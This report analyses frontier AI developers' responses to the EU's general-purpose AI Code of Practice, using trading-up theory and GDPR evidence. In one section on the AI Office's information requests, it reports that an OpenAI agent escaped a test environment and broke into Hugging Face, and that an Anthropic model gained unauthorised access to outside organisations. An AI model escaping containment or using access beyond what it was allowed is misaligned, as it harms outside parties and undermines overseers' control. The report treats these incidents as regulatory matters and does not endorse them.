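# How frontier AI developers responded to the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, and what this shows about trading up

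## What the Code of Practice asks and what signing it changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 to help AI developers comply with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) signed one of its three chapters, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, did not sign. The split could mean that a large market with strict rules leads most firms to raise their standards to match, or that each firm accepts the rules that suit its business. Which explanation is more plausible depends partly on what the companies agreed to by signing. They agreed to less than it may seem, because the Act itself applies to all seven companies whether or not they signed.

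### The duties that apply without a signature

The AI Act entered into force in 2024, and its duties start in stages over several years. Much of it concerns finished products, such as software for screening job applicants. A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which such products can be built on. These rules apply to the provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers.

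Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give the companies that build on its model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which are the most capable general-purpose models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. These providers must test their models (including by deliberately attacking them), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines they run on against theft and intrusion. The Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) counts as having systemic risk unless its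 provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will exceed this threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

This threshold may not stay at a sensible level. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under Article 55. Their statement at the start of *Safety & Security Chapter*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the text, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. They also warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or give providers a quick way to contest it.

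Developers that release open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download and run, can be exempt from the two documentation duties of Article 53. To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with very many users to get separate permission. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it helps small open developers but not a large company whose open-weight model has passed 10^25 operations.

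### The three chapters

Separate groups wrote the Code's three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern all providers. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

The Transparency chapter mostly requires signatories to fill in a Model Documentation Form before placing a model on the EU market. The form covers the model's architecture and size, intended uses, licence, training method, the sources and volume of its data, and the computing power and energy consumed. Signatories keep the form up to date and store it for ten years. The AI Office can ask for it, and signatories must give companies that build on the model the information meant for them within 14 days,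 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code encourages signatories to publish the information but doesn't require it, so outsiders usually cannot tell how well a signatory keeps this commitment.

Under the Copyright chapter, signatories commit to having a single written copyright policy that includes specific measures. EU law allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, unless the rights holder has opted out. Signatories therefore promise that the crawlers they use to collect web pages for training will obey robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers may not fetch, and other widely recognised machine-readable signals. They also promise not to get around paywalls, to exclude websites that European authorities have identified as persistent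 infringers, to take technical steps to prevent their models from reproducing protected works, and to give rights holders a contact point for complaints. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider can do all this and still infringe copyright, since national courts and the EU's Court of Justice decide what copyright law requires.

Most of the training happens outside Europe, but the commitment covers every model that a signatory distributes in the EU. Recital 106 of the Act (a recital is part of the explanatory preamble) states that a provider on the EU market should meet the copyright duty regardless of where the copying for training took place. The aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under laxer copyright rules elsewhere. How far this reaches in practice is unsettled, because a recital guides how a law is interpreted but creates no duty by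 itself, and copyright law does not normally apply to copying done abroad. Still, if a developer sells one model everywhere and its crawler ignored opt-outs when gathering data in the United States, it cannot remove those pages for European customers without training another model.

Safety and Security is by far the most demanding chapter. Its signatories commit to measures that are at least "state of the art", a standard that changes as the field advances. Each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The company must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of its models has reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far and state who in the company is responsible for what. The company must confirm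 the Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk and at least two weeks before releasing that model. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the Framework, and review the Framework at least once a year.

Before release, the signatory then works through a cycle of four steps for the model in question. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each of them, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The company chooses many of the risks to examine, but four are compulsory:

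- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as help with making a weapon;
- cyber offence, meaning help with or automation of attacks on computer systems;
- loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a model;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside these four risks. Under the Code itself, signatories must always assess the four, but fundamental rights are part of a wider list that they must consider when looking for further risks.

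The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the company submits to the AI Office before release and updates as the risks change. In it, the company applies the Framework's general method to one model, and describes the evaluations, the safeguards, the views of outside evaluators, and the reasons for releasing the model. Signatories also promise independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safety restrictions, and agree not to take legal action against people for testing in good faith. They must report serious incidents within set deadlines, the shortest being two days for incidents that disrupt critical infrastructure.

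Most of this information is shared only between the company and the regulator. A signatory has to publish its Framework and reports only in summary form, and only where publication is needed to reduce risk. So when a company posts a framework on its website, other pressures, such as California's SB 53, may have influenced that decision as much as the Code did.

### What a signature changes

The Act's duties apply to every provider on the EU market, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing changes how a company shows that it complies. In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission says that for signatories it will "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence" to the Code, so they know in advance what standard the AI Office will use. The AI Office also accepted that new signatories would need time, for instance to build up their cybersecurity, and said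 that it would treat incomplete implementation as acting in good faith, not as breaking a commitment.

A company that signs and follows the Code could still, in principle, be found to have breached the Act. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the Code creates no presumption of conformity, under which a company that follows a recognised standard counts as compliant until someone proves otherwise. The Act reserves that presumption for formal European standards. Signing does have one further advantage, because Article 101 obliges the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine.

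A provider that has not signed must show compliance through alternative adequate means, which can be any method that satisfies the AI Office. It has to report its measures and explain why they are sufficient, and the European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing them with the measures in the Code. The Commission also warns that these providers "may" face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. So a company that rejects the Code may well end up explaining its measures by comparison with the Code. How strong this pressure is is hard to judge from outside, since the warning is loosely worded and appears in a non-binding set of questions and answers.

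A signatory may formally withdraw at any time, and when the Code changes, the Commission has to invite signatories to sign the new version. A signature is therefore limited evidence of a lasting commitment, but companies that stay on the list for years are choosing to do so.

A company can sign only one chapter because each chapter is a way of showing compliance with particular duties in the AI Act. A provider that leaves out a chapter loses that benefit only for the duties the chapter covers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it can rely on the Code for Article 55 but must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means. The safety chapter is optional for a company that has no model with systemic risk, so a small firm that signs the Code commits to much less than OpenAI or Google.

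### Who is on the list

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, the Commission announced the first signatories. Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that there were 26 and that Meta had already refused to sign. The Commission's web page later listed 28 companies and, separately, xAI, which had signed only one chapter. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21, again with xAI separate.

Eight names had gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission's page doesn't explain the changes. The firms may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have cleaned up the list. Some of the firms may have gone because they had no general-purpose model of their own on the market. The Commission had opened the Code to "potential future" providers as well as existing ones,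 and a firm that never became a provider would have no compliance to demonstrate. This is a guess based on the rules, and neither the firms nor the Commission have confirmed it.

No frontier developer joined or left between the two versions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI appear in both, and xAI is listed for the same single chapter in both. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba appear in neither. The fall from 28 to 21 therefore does not indicate that large developers are turning away from the Code.

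### From duties to enforcement

The duties for providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, so companies that signed in the summer of 2025 did so twelve months before they could be fined for a breach. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission still regards as its first tool. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

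The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. For the largest developers, the percentage is the higher limit.

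The AI Office used the first of these powers within the month. Accounts of the date vary because they describe different events. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the requests on 24 August 2026. This is probably the best evidence available, since Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU. It also fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an interview-based article of 26 August in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives 1 September, the date of a later public statement by the Commission.

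The Commission did not name the recipients. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a spokesman's figure of more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and treats the requests as a single batch about safety, security and training. Euractiv more precisely reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security against theft, access for outside evaluators, and the monitoring of models in use. Mätzler likewise describes additional questions under Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The figure of 30 therefore probably refers to the copyright questions, while the safety questions went to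 a smaller group, which may overlap with the larger one.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only recipients publicly named. Euronews identified them on 14 October and linked the requests to two incidents that summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers such incidents. It is not publicly known whether Google, Meta or xAI received safety questions. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral gave Euractiv no immediate answer in August.

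These requests are the first real test of the lighter scrutiny the Commission had offered signatories, and the result is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed every chapter and still received formal questions, apparently because of what their models had done. But Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, and such dialogue is much of what signing is supposed to bring. At least nine of the companies that received the copyright questions had not signed the Code, since the Commission's list of signatories had the same 21 names in August as in September, or 22 with xAI. Without the recipients' names, nobody outside the Commission can work out whether it was more likely to question non-signatories.

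A request for information is a mild measure, since a company that ignores one can expect a second request before it is fined for failing to reply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had since changed, and whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The signatories also objected that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

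## What the theory of trading up predicts

The theory that a large market with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere grew out of car regulation. From the 1960s, California limited exhaust emissions more tightly than the rest of the United States, and similar limits later spread across the country. The political scientist David Vogel described this in *Trading Up* (1995) and called it the California effect. The effect is the opposite of a common worry about globalisation, that governments will weaken their protections to compete for business.

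In Vogel's account, California's car standard spread through legislation, because companies that already had to meet strict rules in one place lobbied for similar rules in others. In the popular account, carmakers built all their American cars to California's standard because making two versions of each model cost more. Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects*, a 2022 study of privacy law, that Vogel did not claim this.

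The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied the idea to the EU in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both about what she named the Brussels effect, and gave the firm's own costs a central place. The literature distinguishes two forms. In a de facto Brussels effect, firms follow EU rules worldwide although the rules bind only their EU business. In a de jure Brussels effect, other governments write rules modelled on those of the EU, which is closer to what Vogel described. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists Bradford's five conditions:

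- The EU market is large enough that firms want to be in it.
- The EU has the regulatory capacity to design rules and impose them.
- The rules are strict, so a firm that meets them will probably meet other countries' rules too.
- The targets are inelastic, which roughly means that business will not move out of reach or dry up because of the rules.
- The product or conduct is non-divisible, meaning that one standard everywhere costs a firm less than separate standards for separate markets.

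The first four conditions mainly explain why a company would stay in Europe and obey the rules there, while non-divisibility explains why it would follow those rules for American customers too. Bradford distinguishes technical non-divisibility, where a firm cannot separate its European business from the rest, from economic non-divisibility, where it could but would lose money. A single standard also helps a firm keep a uniform global brand.

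For frontier AI developers, the inelasticity condition holds only in part. The AI Act applies to any provider on the EU market, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its headquarters. But it can withhold a model from Europe. A developer that sells access over the internet has no European factory to close, and it can release the model there a few months later if it changes its mind.

### The forecast for AI

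In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) used these conditions to model a firm's response to a new EU rule as two decisions. The firm first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a second, non-compliant version for the rest of the world. A de facto Brussels effect occurs when the firm stays and also sells the compliant product outside the EU.

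On the first decision, they expected most large firms to stay in the European market. They roughly estimated Europe's share of the world AI market at about 20 percent based on AI spending, 22 percent based on its share of the software market, and 15 percent based on its share of world output. They concluded that the share was probably at least 15 percent. Leaving would mean giving up a lot of revenue, though these estimates also imply that most of a global firm's customers are elsewhere.

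The second decision depends on profits outside Europe. Slightly simplified, a firm will sell the compliant product everywhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

Here R₁ is the revenue the compliant product would bring in outside Europe, and V₁ is the running cost of complying for those customers. R₂ and V₂ are the same amounts for a separate, non-compliant product. F is the one-off cost of making the separate product meet other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining both products. The one-off cost of meeting the EU rule appears on neither side because the firm has already paid it to stay in Europe. So a rule that requires a large initial investment but little spending afterwards should spread more easily than one that adds a cost to every sale.

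D depends heavily on how early in development the two versions have to separate. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early split "early forking". A company can add a notice to a chatbot's opening screen for European users at almost no cost. But if it has to change how it trains the underlying model for them, it needs to do two training runs and maintain two systems.

They were most confident about large US technology companies selling what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software for managing workers or AI in medical devices. Among the requirements they expected to spread more readily than others were risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. For foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, they judged an effect "likely for some", depending on how large the market for high-risk uses became, whether the final Act would cover general-purpose models,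 and whether compliance would require early forking. The final Act does cover them. Still, their strongest prediction was about finished products, so applying it to the Code extends it to a case they treated more cautiously.

They also thought an effect more likely in a market with few large firms, because such firms can more easily settle on the same compliance strategy, and none then loses ground to a competitor with laxer standards. Their example is the EU's 2016 code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which Google, Facebook and other large platforms applied worldwide. That code is a close precedent because it was also voluntary. They thought an effect on Chinese companies less likely, because most of the dominant ones sold little abroad and those that sold more tended to have separate products already.

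### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer earns 20 from its EU business. Following an EU rule costs it 3 if it does so worldwide and 2 if it does so only in the EU, but the EU-only option also means keeping two versions of the product, which costs another 4. The developer keeps 20 − 3 = 17 with one worldwide standard, 20 − 2 − 4 = 14 with an EU-only standard, and nothing if it leaves the EU market. It therefore stays and follows the rule everywhere.

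If the rule and the market stay the same but keeping two versions costs only 0.5, the EU-only standard leaves 20 − 2 − 0.5 = 17.5, which is more than 17. The company still stays in Europe and obeys the rule there, but its customers elsewhere notice no change.

The revenue of 20 appears in both calculations, so it does not affect whether the firm chooses one standard or two. A large European market keeps the firm in Europe, but the choice of standards depends on whether extending the rule abroad costs more than maintaining two versions. In the example, extending it costs 1. For a firm with far more business outside Europe, it might cost 10, because the rule slows every release or makes the product less useful to many more customers. One worldwide standard would then leave 20 − 12 = 8, and separate versions would be more profitable even at the higher cost of 4. Frankenreiter therefore predicts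 that, if costs are the reason, the firms most likely to adopt a strict standard everywhere are small ones and those with a large share of their business in the strict market.

### What a firm can confine to Europe

Each chapter of the Code mixes measures that a company could easily confine to Europe with measures that it could not.

A company could easily apply most of the Transparency chapter only in the EU. Filling in the documentation form doesn't change the AI model, and regulators elsewhere receive the form only if the company sends it. Extending the chapter to other countries would also be easy, since the company has already written the information down and could give it to business customers in Brazil or Japan as well. Because either option would cost almost nothing, the theory predicts little about which one a company will choose. The choice will probably depend on other considerations,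 such as whether customers ask for the information or competitors could learn from it.

The commitments in the Copyright chapter differ more in how easily a company can limit them to Europe. A company can set up a complaints address only for European rights holders, and it could filter out reproduced protected text only for users in the EU. But the commitment to respect opt-outs when crawling affects the training data, and so the model that everyone uses. Undoing it outside Europe would require a second model, the most expensive form of early forking. This commitment is therefore among those most likely to have worldwide effect, if the company keeps it.

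In the Safety and Security chapter, reports to the AI Office and deadlines for reporting incidents are easy to confine to the EU. Testing is harder to confine, because a company that finds before release that a model can help someone make a biological weapon knows this about the model it sells everywhere. Security against theft is harder still, because a thief who copies the weights from a server in Texas has the same model that European customers use. Whether safeguards can be confined depends on how they are built. A company could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which affects all users, or run a separate filter only in some regions.

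A company can also treat markets differently by releasing a model in them at different times. The Code ties its deadlines to a model's release in the EU, so a developer could release a model in the United States before finishing the work the Code requires. The tests would still cover the same model, but they would come too late to influence the US release. Companies can do this even when complying with a rule in one market seems to require complying everywhere, though outsiders can easily see when a European launch is delayed.

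Non-divisibility also gives companies a reason to fight a rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule costs a company 2 in Europe and would cost it 10 elsewhere. If the company can limit compliance to Europe for an extra 0.5, its total cost is 2.5, and it has little reason to spend more than that on lobbying or legal disputes. If it cannot, compliance costs 12, so it has reason to spend far more on weakening or avoiding the rule. Companies therefore have most reason to resist the rules with the widest potential reach, at least where compliance is expensive outside Europe.

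Almada makes a related point about "active resistance". The businesses that spread EU rules by lobbying for them abroad may turn their influence against the EU if they find the rules too cumbersome, or think they can avoid them by differentiating their products. The two explanations of the split over the Code make different predictions about burdensome rules that a company cannot confine to the EU. Trading up predicts that the company will give in and apply such a rule worldwide, while selective compliance predicts that it will refuse the rule, delay the product or do the minimum. Both predict that companies will accept rules that are easy to follow, so acceptance of those rules does little to show which explanation is right.

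### What happened with privacy law

Researchers have tested these claims most directly in data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them, such as the right to have it deleted. Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere, and supporters of the theory took this as confirmation. Frankenreiter examined whether these two companies were typical.

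The study tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites, weekly where copies existed, from November 2017 to October 2019. It included 357 popular US websites run by companies outside the EU. The comparison group was 336 websites that were either German or British, or European versions of international ones. The GDPR did not require the US websites to give American users anything. If separating American users from European ones was too expensive, the US websites' policies for Americans should have changed in much the same way as policies for Europeans.

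The policies for Americans also changed, but less than those for Europeans. Between April and July 2018, half of the US websites rewrote at least a tenth of their policy, compared with about 6 percent over a similar period the previous winter. The average US policy grew by 17 percent, while the average European one grew by 60 percent. Only 18 percent of the US websites rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook had. The sample also included 67 services with separate policies for Americans and Europeans, which removes the objection that the two groups of websites were simply different. About half of these services added noticeably more new text to the European policy than to the American one.

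Changes to the text of a privacy policy do not necessarily give users new rights. Pinterest, for example, showed everyone the same policy but reserved several rights for users in Europe. Frankenreiter therefore used a hand-coded sample that included 150 of the US websites. He checked each policy for nine things that the GDPR requires, seven of which are rights for users. Most companies that improved their policies excluded Americans from the improvements. By October 2018, 52 of the 150 websites met most of the nine requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for American users. On average, the websites met 2.98 requirements for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans.

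Frankenreiter then looked at the 70 US websites that had strengthened their policies for at least some users, to see which treated all users alike. The cost explanation predicts that smaller websites and those with many European visitors would be more likely to do so. But larger websites were more likely to treat everyone alike, and the share of European visitors made no clear difference. In the model, an online shop with 22 million visits a month had about a 24 percent chance of doing so, and one with 113 million had about a 40 percent chance. For a dating or adult website with 22 million visits, the chance was about 81 percent.

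Dating websites probably don't find it especially expensive to tell Americans from Europeans, but their users care a great deal about privacy. Frankenreiter therefore suggests that these companies adopted European standards to win customers' trust. The largest companies may have hoped to persuade American regulators that no new law was needed. In a summary of the study for the online magazine ProMarket, Frankenreiter notes that Facebook announced its worldwide policy during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when it badly needed to reassure both users and regulators.

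Several of the companies in the study now develop frontier AI models, and they did not all react the same way. Google and Facebook (now Meta) changed their policies for everyone. Amazon rewrote its European policies but not its American one, and WhatsApp, which Facebook already owned, did much the same. Despite its worldwide policy, Facebook asked European users to opt in to facial recognition but switched it on automatically for many Americans. A company's promise to treat everyone alike is therefore weak evidence unless someone checks what it does.

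Frankenreiter's data end before California's privacy law took effect in January 2020, so the study does not test whether companies gave Californian rights to all Americans, as many people expected. The results cast some doubt on that expectation, although Frankenreiter acknowledges that companies may find it harder to separate users by state than by country.

The study had no comparison group outside the GDPR's influence, because almost any website could have European visitors, so Frankenreiter had to rely on the timing and content of the changes. It also examined privacy policies, which don't show how a website works. In another study that Frankenreiter discusses, Peukert and colleagues found that websites reduced their use of outside services, such as trackers, even where the GDPR did not apply. A website has to build such services into its pages, whereas it can limit a right to Europeans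 with one sentence. Other measures of rights also give higher figures. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 thesis by Jeremy Colvin, who found that 58 percent of popular websites offered Americans both deletion and a copy of their data. Colvin counted two rights and Frankenreiter nine requirements, so the results are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make the exact level of worldwide adoption uncertain.

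The privacy evidence supports the distinction between parts that a firm can confine and parts that it cannot. Companies confined legal rights to Europe with little trouble, while at least one change to how websites worked spread beyond Europe. In the Code, documentation for the AI Office resembles the legal rights, and the choice of training data resembles the trackers. The evidence counts against the stronger claim that digital companies generally find it too expensive to run two standards. It is less informative about models that are expensive to train, and Frankenreiter allows in a ProMarket summary that products such as cars may be harder to customise than digital services.

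### The dispute over the AI Act

The main sceptical case appeared in 2022, before the Act was final. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler argued that the effect would be strong in some areas and weak in most others. Makers of machinery and medical devices would probably follow EU rules everywhere, because running a second production line is expensive. Most software is more flexible. A company that builds hiring tools already makes separate models for different jobs and languages, so it can follow the Act only for those it sells in Europe. It might keep performance logs everywhere, because logging takes little extra work once the code is written, but it would probably not pay for human oversight where no law required it.

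In his Brookings article, Engler made an exception for platforms that connect users across borders. LinkedIn's recommendation systems, for example, learn from its whole network, so a change made for Europe tends to affect everyone. He also predicted that websites would tell users worldwide when they were talking to a chatbot, because the notice costs almost nothing.

A frontier model resembles both LinkedIn and the hiring tool. A developer trains one model at great expense and sells it around the world, which favours a single standard. But it can vary the model's filters, account settings and terms of use by country. Engler's argument therefore applies mostly to these features, and rather little to training data or tests of the model itself.

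Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, questions the view that Europe sets the world's rules and offers experimentalist governance, a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, as an alternative. In this theory, governments facing the same problem don't know which rules will work, so each tries its own, watches the others and copies what seems useful. Crum thinks this fits AI better for three reasons. AI brings deep uncertainty rather than a short list of known risks. Companies may want regulation because it helps customers trust their products. And a few giants may not come to dominate the AI market the way they dominate much of the internet economy.

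The argument about uncertainty is the strongest of these, and it raises a particular difficulty for the Code. Crum describes the AI Act as procedural and open-ended, and the safety chapter fits that description because each company writes its own framework. A company that follows its framework worldwide is partly following its own policy, so it is hard to say how much of the standard came from the EU.

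The other two reasons are less persuasive here. One is that customers may trust a product more if it meets EU rules, which gives companies a reason to follow those rules everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung count this among the forces that spread EU standards. The other is concentration, since the safety chapter applies to so few providers that they can watch one another closely.

Marco Almada and Anca Radu also question whether the Act is strict enough. They argue that the EU wrote it largely as a product-safety law, which is a poor way to protect fundamental rights. According to Almada, the EU's limited powers over such rights mean that other countries may adopt stricter rules. A company that met the EU standard would then fall short in those countries, and the standard would lose much of its appeal as a single worldwide rule. In Crum's summary, Almada and Radu do not rule out the Act becoming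 a global standard, but fear that it would then spread weak protection for rights. Their argument applies more to high-risk products, such as software for screening job applicants, than to the Code's safety chapter, which deals mainly with large-scale harm.

Almada also mentions "friction", meaning unintentional obstacles. For example, many countries lack the experts to apply rules like the EU's. This slows the de jure effect, since other governments cannot easily copy the Act. Friction has less effect on whether a company that already complies in Europe does the same abroad.

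*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Brussels Times, answers the sceptics with newer evidence from a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of the companies that cited the AI Act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. The piece also argues that running separate AI governance systems for different markets may be too complex and risky for global companies.

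These figures show that American companies pay attention to the Act, which they must do anyway if they sell in Europe, but not that any company changed how it treats customers elsewhere. The Brussels Times acknowledges that some US firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services. Crum wrote in August 2025 that it was too early to judge the Act's effect from evidence, and a count of mentions is not enough to judge it.

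### Four tests for each company

The two decisions Siegmann and Anderljung describe provide two questions to ask about each company, and the privacy evidence shows why two more are needed.

1. Does it stay in the EU market? A company that leaves, or keeps its best models out, has avoided the rule. A delay counts as a partial exit.
2. Does it meet the EU rule there? Without enforcement, a company can stay and ignore the rule, and then there is no European standard for it to spread.
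3. Does it do the same elsewhere? This requires evidence about models, safeguards or documents outside Europe. A global privacy policy did not stop Facebook from treating Americans differently.
4. Would it have done so anyway? If a company tests its models because customers, investors or its own staff want it to, the EU has not caused the testing.

A company is a clear case of a de facto Brussels effect only if it passes the first three tests and would have acted differently without the EU. A company can pass a test for one chapter of the Code and fail it for another, so each practice needs its own assessment.

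A signature on the Code settles none of the four. A developer could sign every chapter, send the AI Office all the required reports, and switch on its strictest filters only for users in the EU. It would have kept its promises, but customers elsewhere would have gained little from those filters. Another developer might have tested all its models for years and signed because the Code asked for little that was new. In that case, the Code would not have caused the developer's worldwide testing.

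A refusal is just as inconclusive. A developer that rejects the Code but stays in Europe might decide that the simplest way to comply with the AI Act is to train one model that complies with European opt-outs from data use and sell it everywhere. The Act would then have caused a de facto Brussels effect even though the developer never signed the Code. A refusal may still show which duties a company finds burdensome, especially if it objects to some chapters and accepts others.

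The fourth test is the hardest, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the EU. If a company adopted a practice before the EU proposed to require it, the EU is unlikely to be the cause. But companies may prepare for a law long before it applies, so a practice adopted in the meantime may still be a response to the law. Frankenreiter checked for early compliance with the GDPR, which the EU adopted two years before it took effect, and found that few if any US websites had met many of its requirements early. Frontier developers may have behaved differently, since they had years of public drafts and negotiations to react to before the Commission published the Code.

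The EU may also be only part of the cause. Frankenreiter describes how a law can make a practice profitable in places where the law does not apply. Once a company has paid the one-off cost of a new testing system for Europe, it may find that customers elsewhere will pay for tested models too, and so extend the system abroad. This is still European influence, because the company would not have built the system without the EU, but it is less secure than influence that comes from non-divisibility. A company that could run two standards can drop the stricter one abroad when demand changes. Airbnb offered deletion of personal data to all users in April 2018, but by January 2019 it promised full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

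## OpenAI and Anthropic: signing in full

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both announced in July 2025 that they would sign all three chapters of the Code. AI models are the main business of both companies, so they had a clear reason to stay in Europe. Both had also published safety policies in 2023, before the Code existed, which helps explain why they signed but makes it harder to tell whether signing changed what they do.

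### Why they signed

In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign the Code. It also announced a "European Rollout", a programme of partnerships with governments, schools and businesses. It said EU countries were among its top markets worldwide for subscribers, developers and business customers. It had applied to join consortia for the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres, and it offered to help governments raise funds for AI start-ups. It described the Code as a "springboard" for developing AI in Europe.

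The announcement fits the prediction that firms stay in a large market and accept its rules. It also points to a motive that Bradford's conditions leave out, the hope of winning government contracts, which gives a company reason to stay on good terms with governments whatever it would cost to run two standards. OpenAI would sign only if the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the text as it stood. It also asked the EU to assess how its rules might affect the supply of training data.

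Anthropic announced its decision on 21 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*, and gave more weight to principle. Anthropic wrote that the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, which the company had long supported, and that the Code's mandatory frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It also cited an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. It wanted the rules to stay flexible because developers are still working out how to assess the risks the Code lists.

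OpenAI likewise presented signing as a continuation of what it already did. It pointed to its 2023 Preparedness Framework, its use of outside testers, and its system cards, the reports on testing and limitations published with its major models. Companies have an interest in presenting new obligations as existing practice, so these claims need checking. Both companies have since published frameworks written for regulators, and comparing these with their older policies shows how much is new.

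### Where OpenAI's framework comes from

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. It said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The new document is both the safety framework that SB 53 requires in California and the public summary, for the EU, of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework, whose full version goes to the AI Office.

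Most of the document's main elements closely match one of the two sets of rules or OpenAI's own earlier policy:

| Part of the framework | Closest match |
|---|---|
| Definitions of cyber offence and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | The Code, almost word for word |
| Harmful manipulation as a risk category | The Code |
| Loss of control | The Code's definition, plus SB 53's clause on conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it |
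| Severe harm that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | SB 53 |
| The upper two tiers for cyber offence and for biological and chemical threats | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 |
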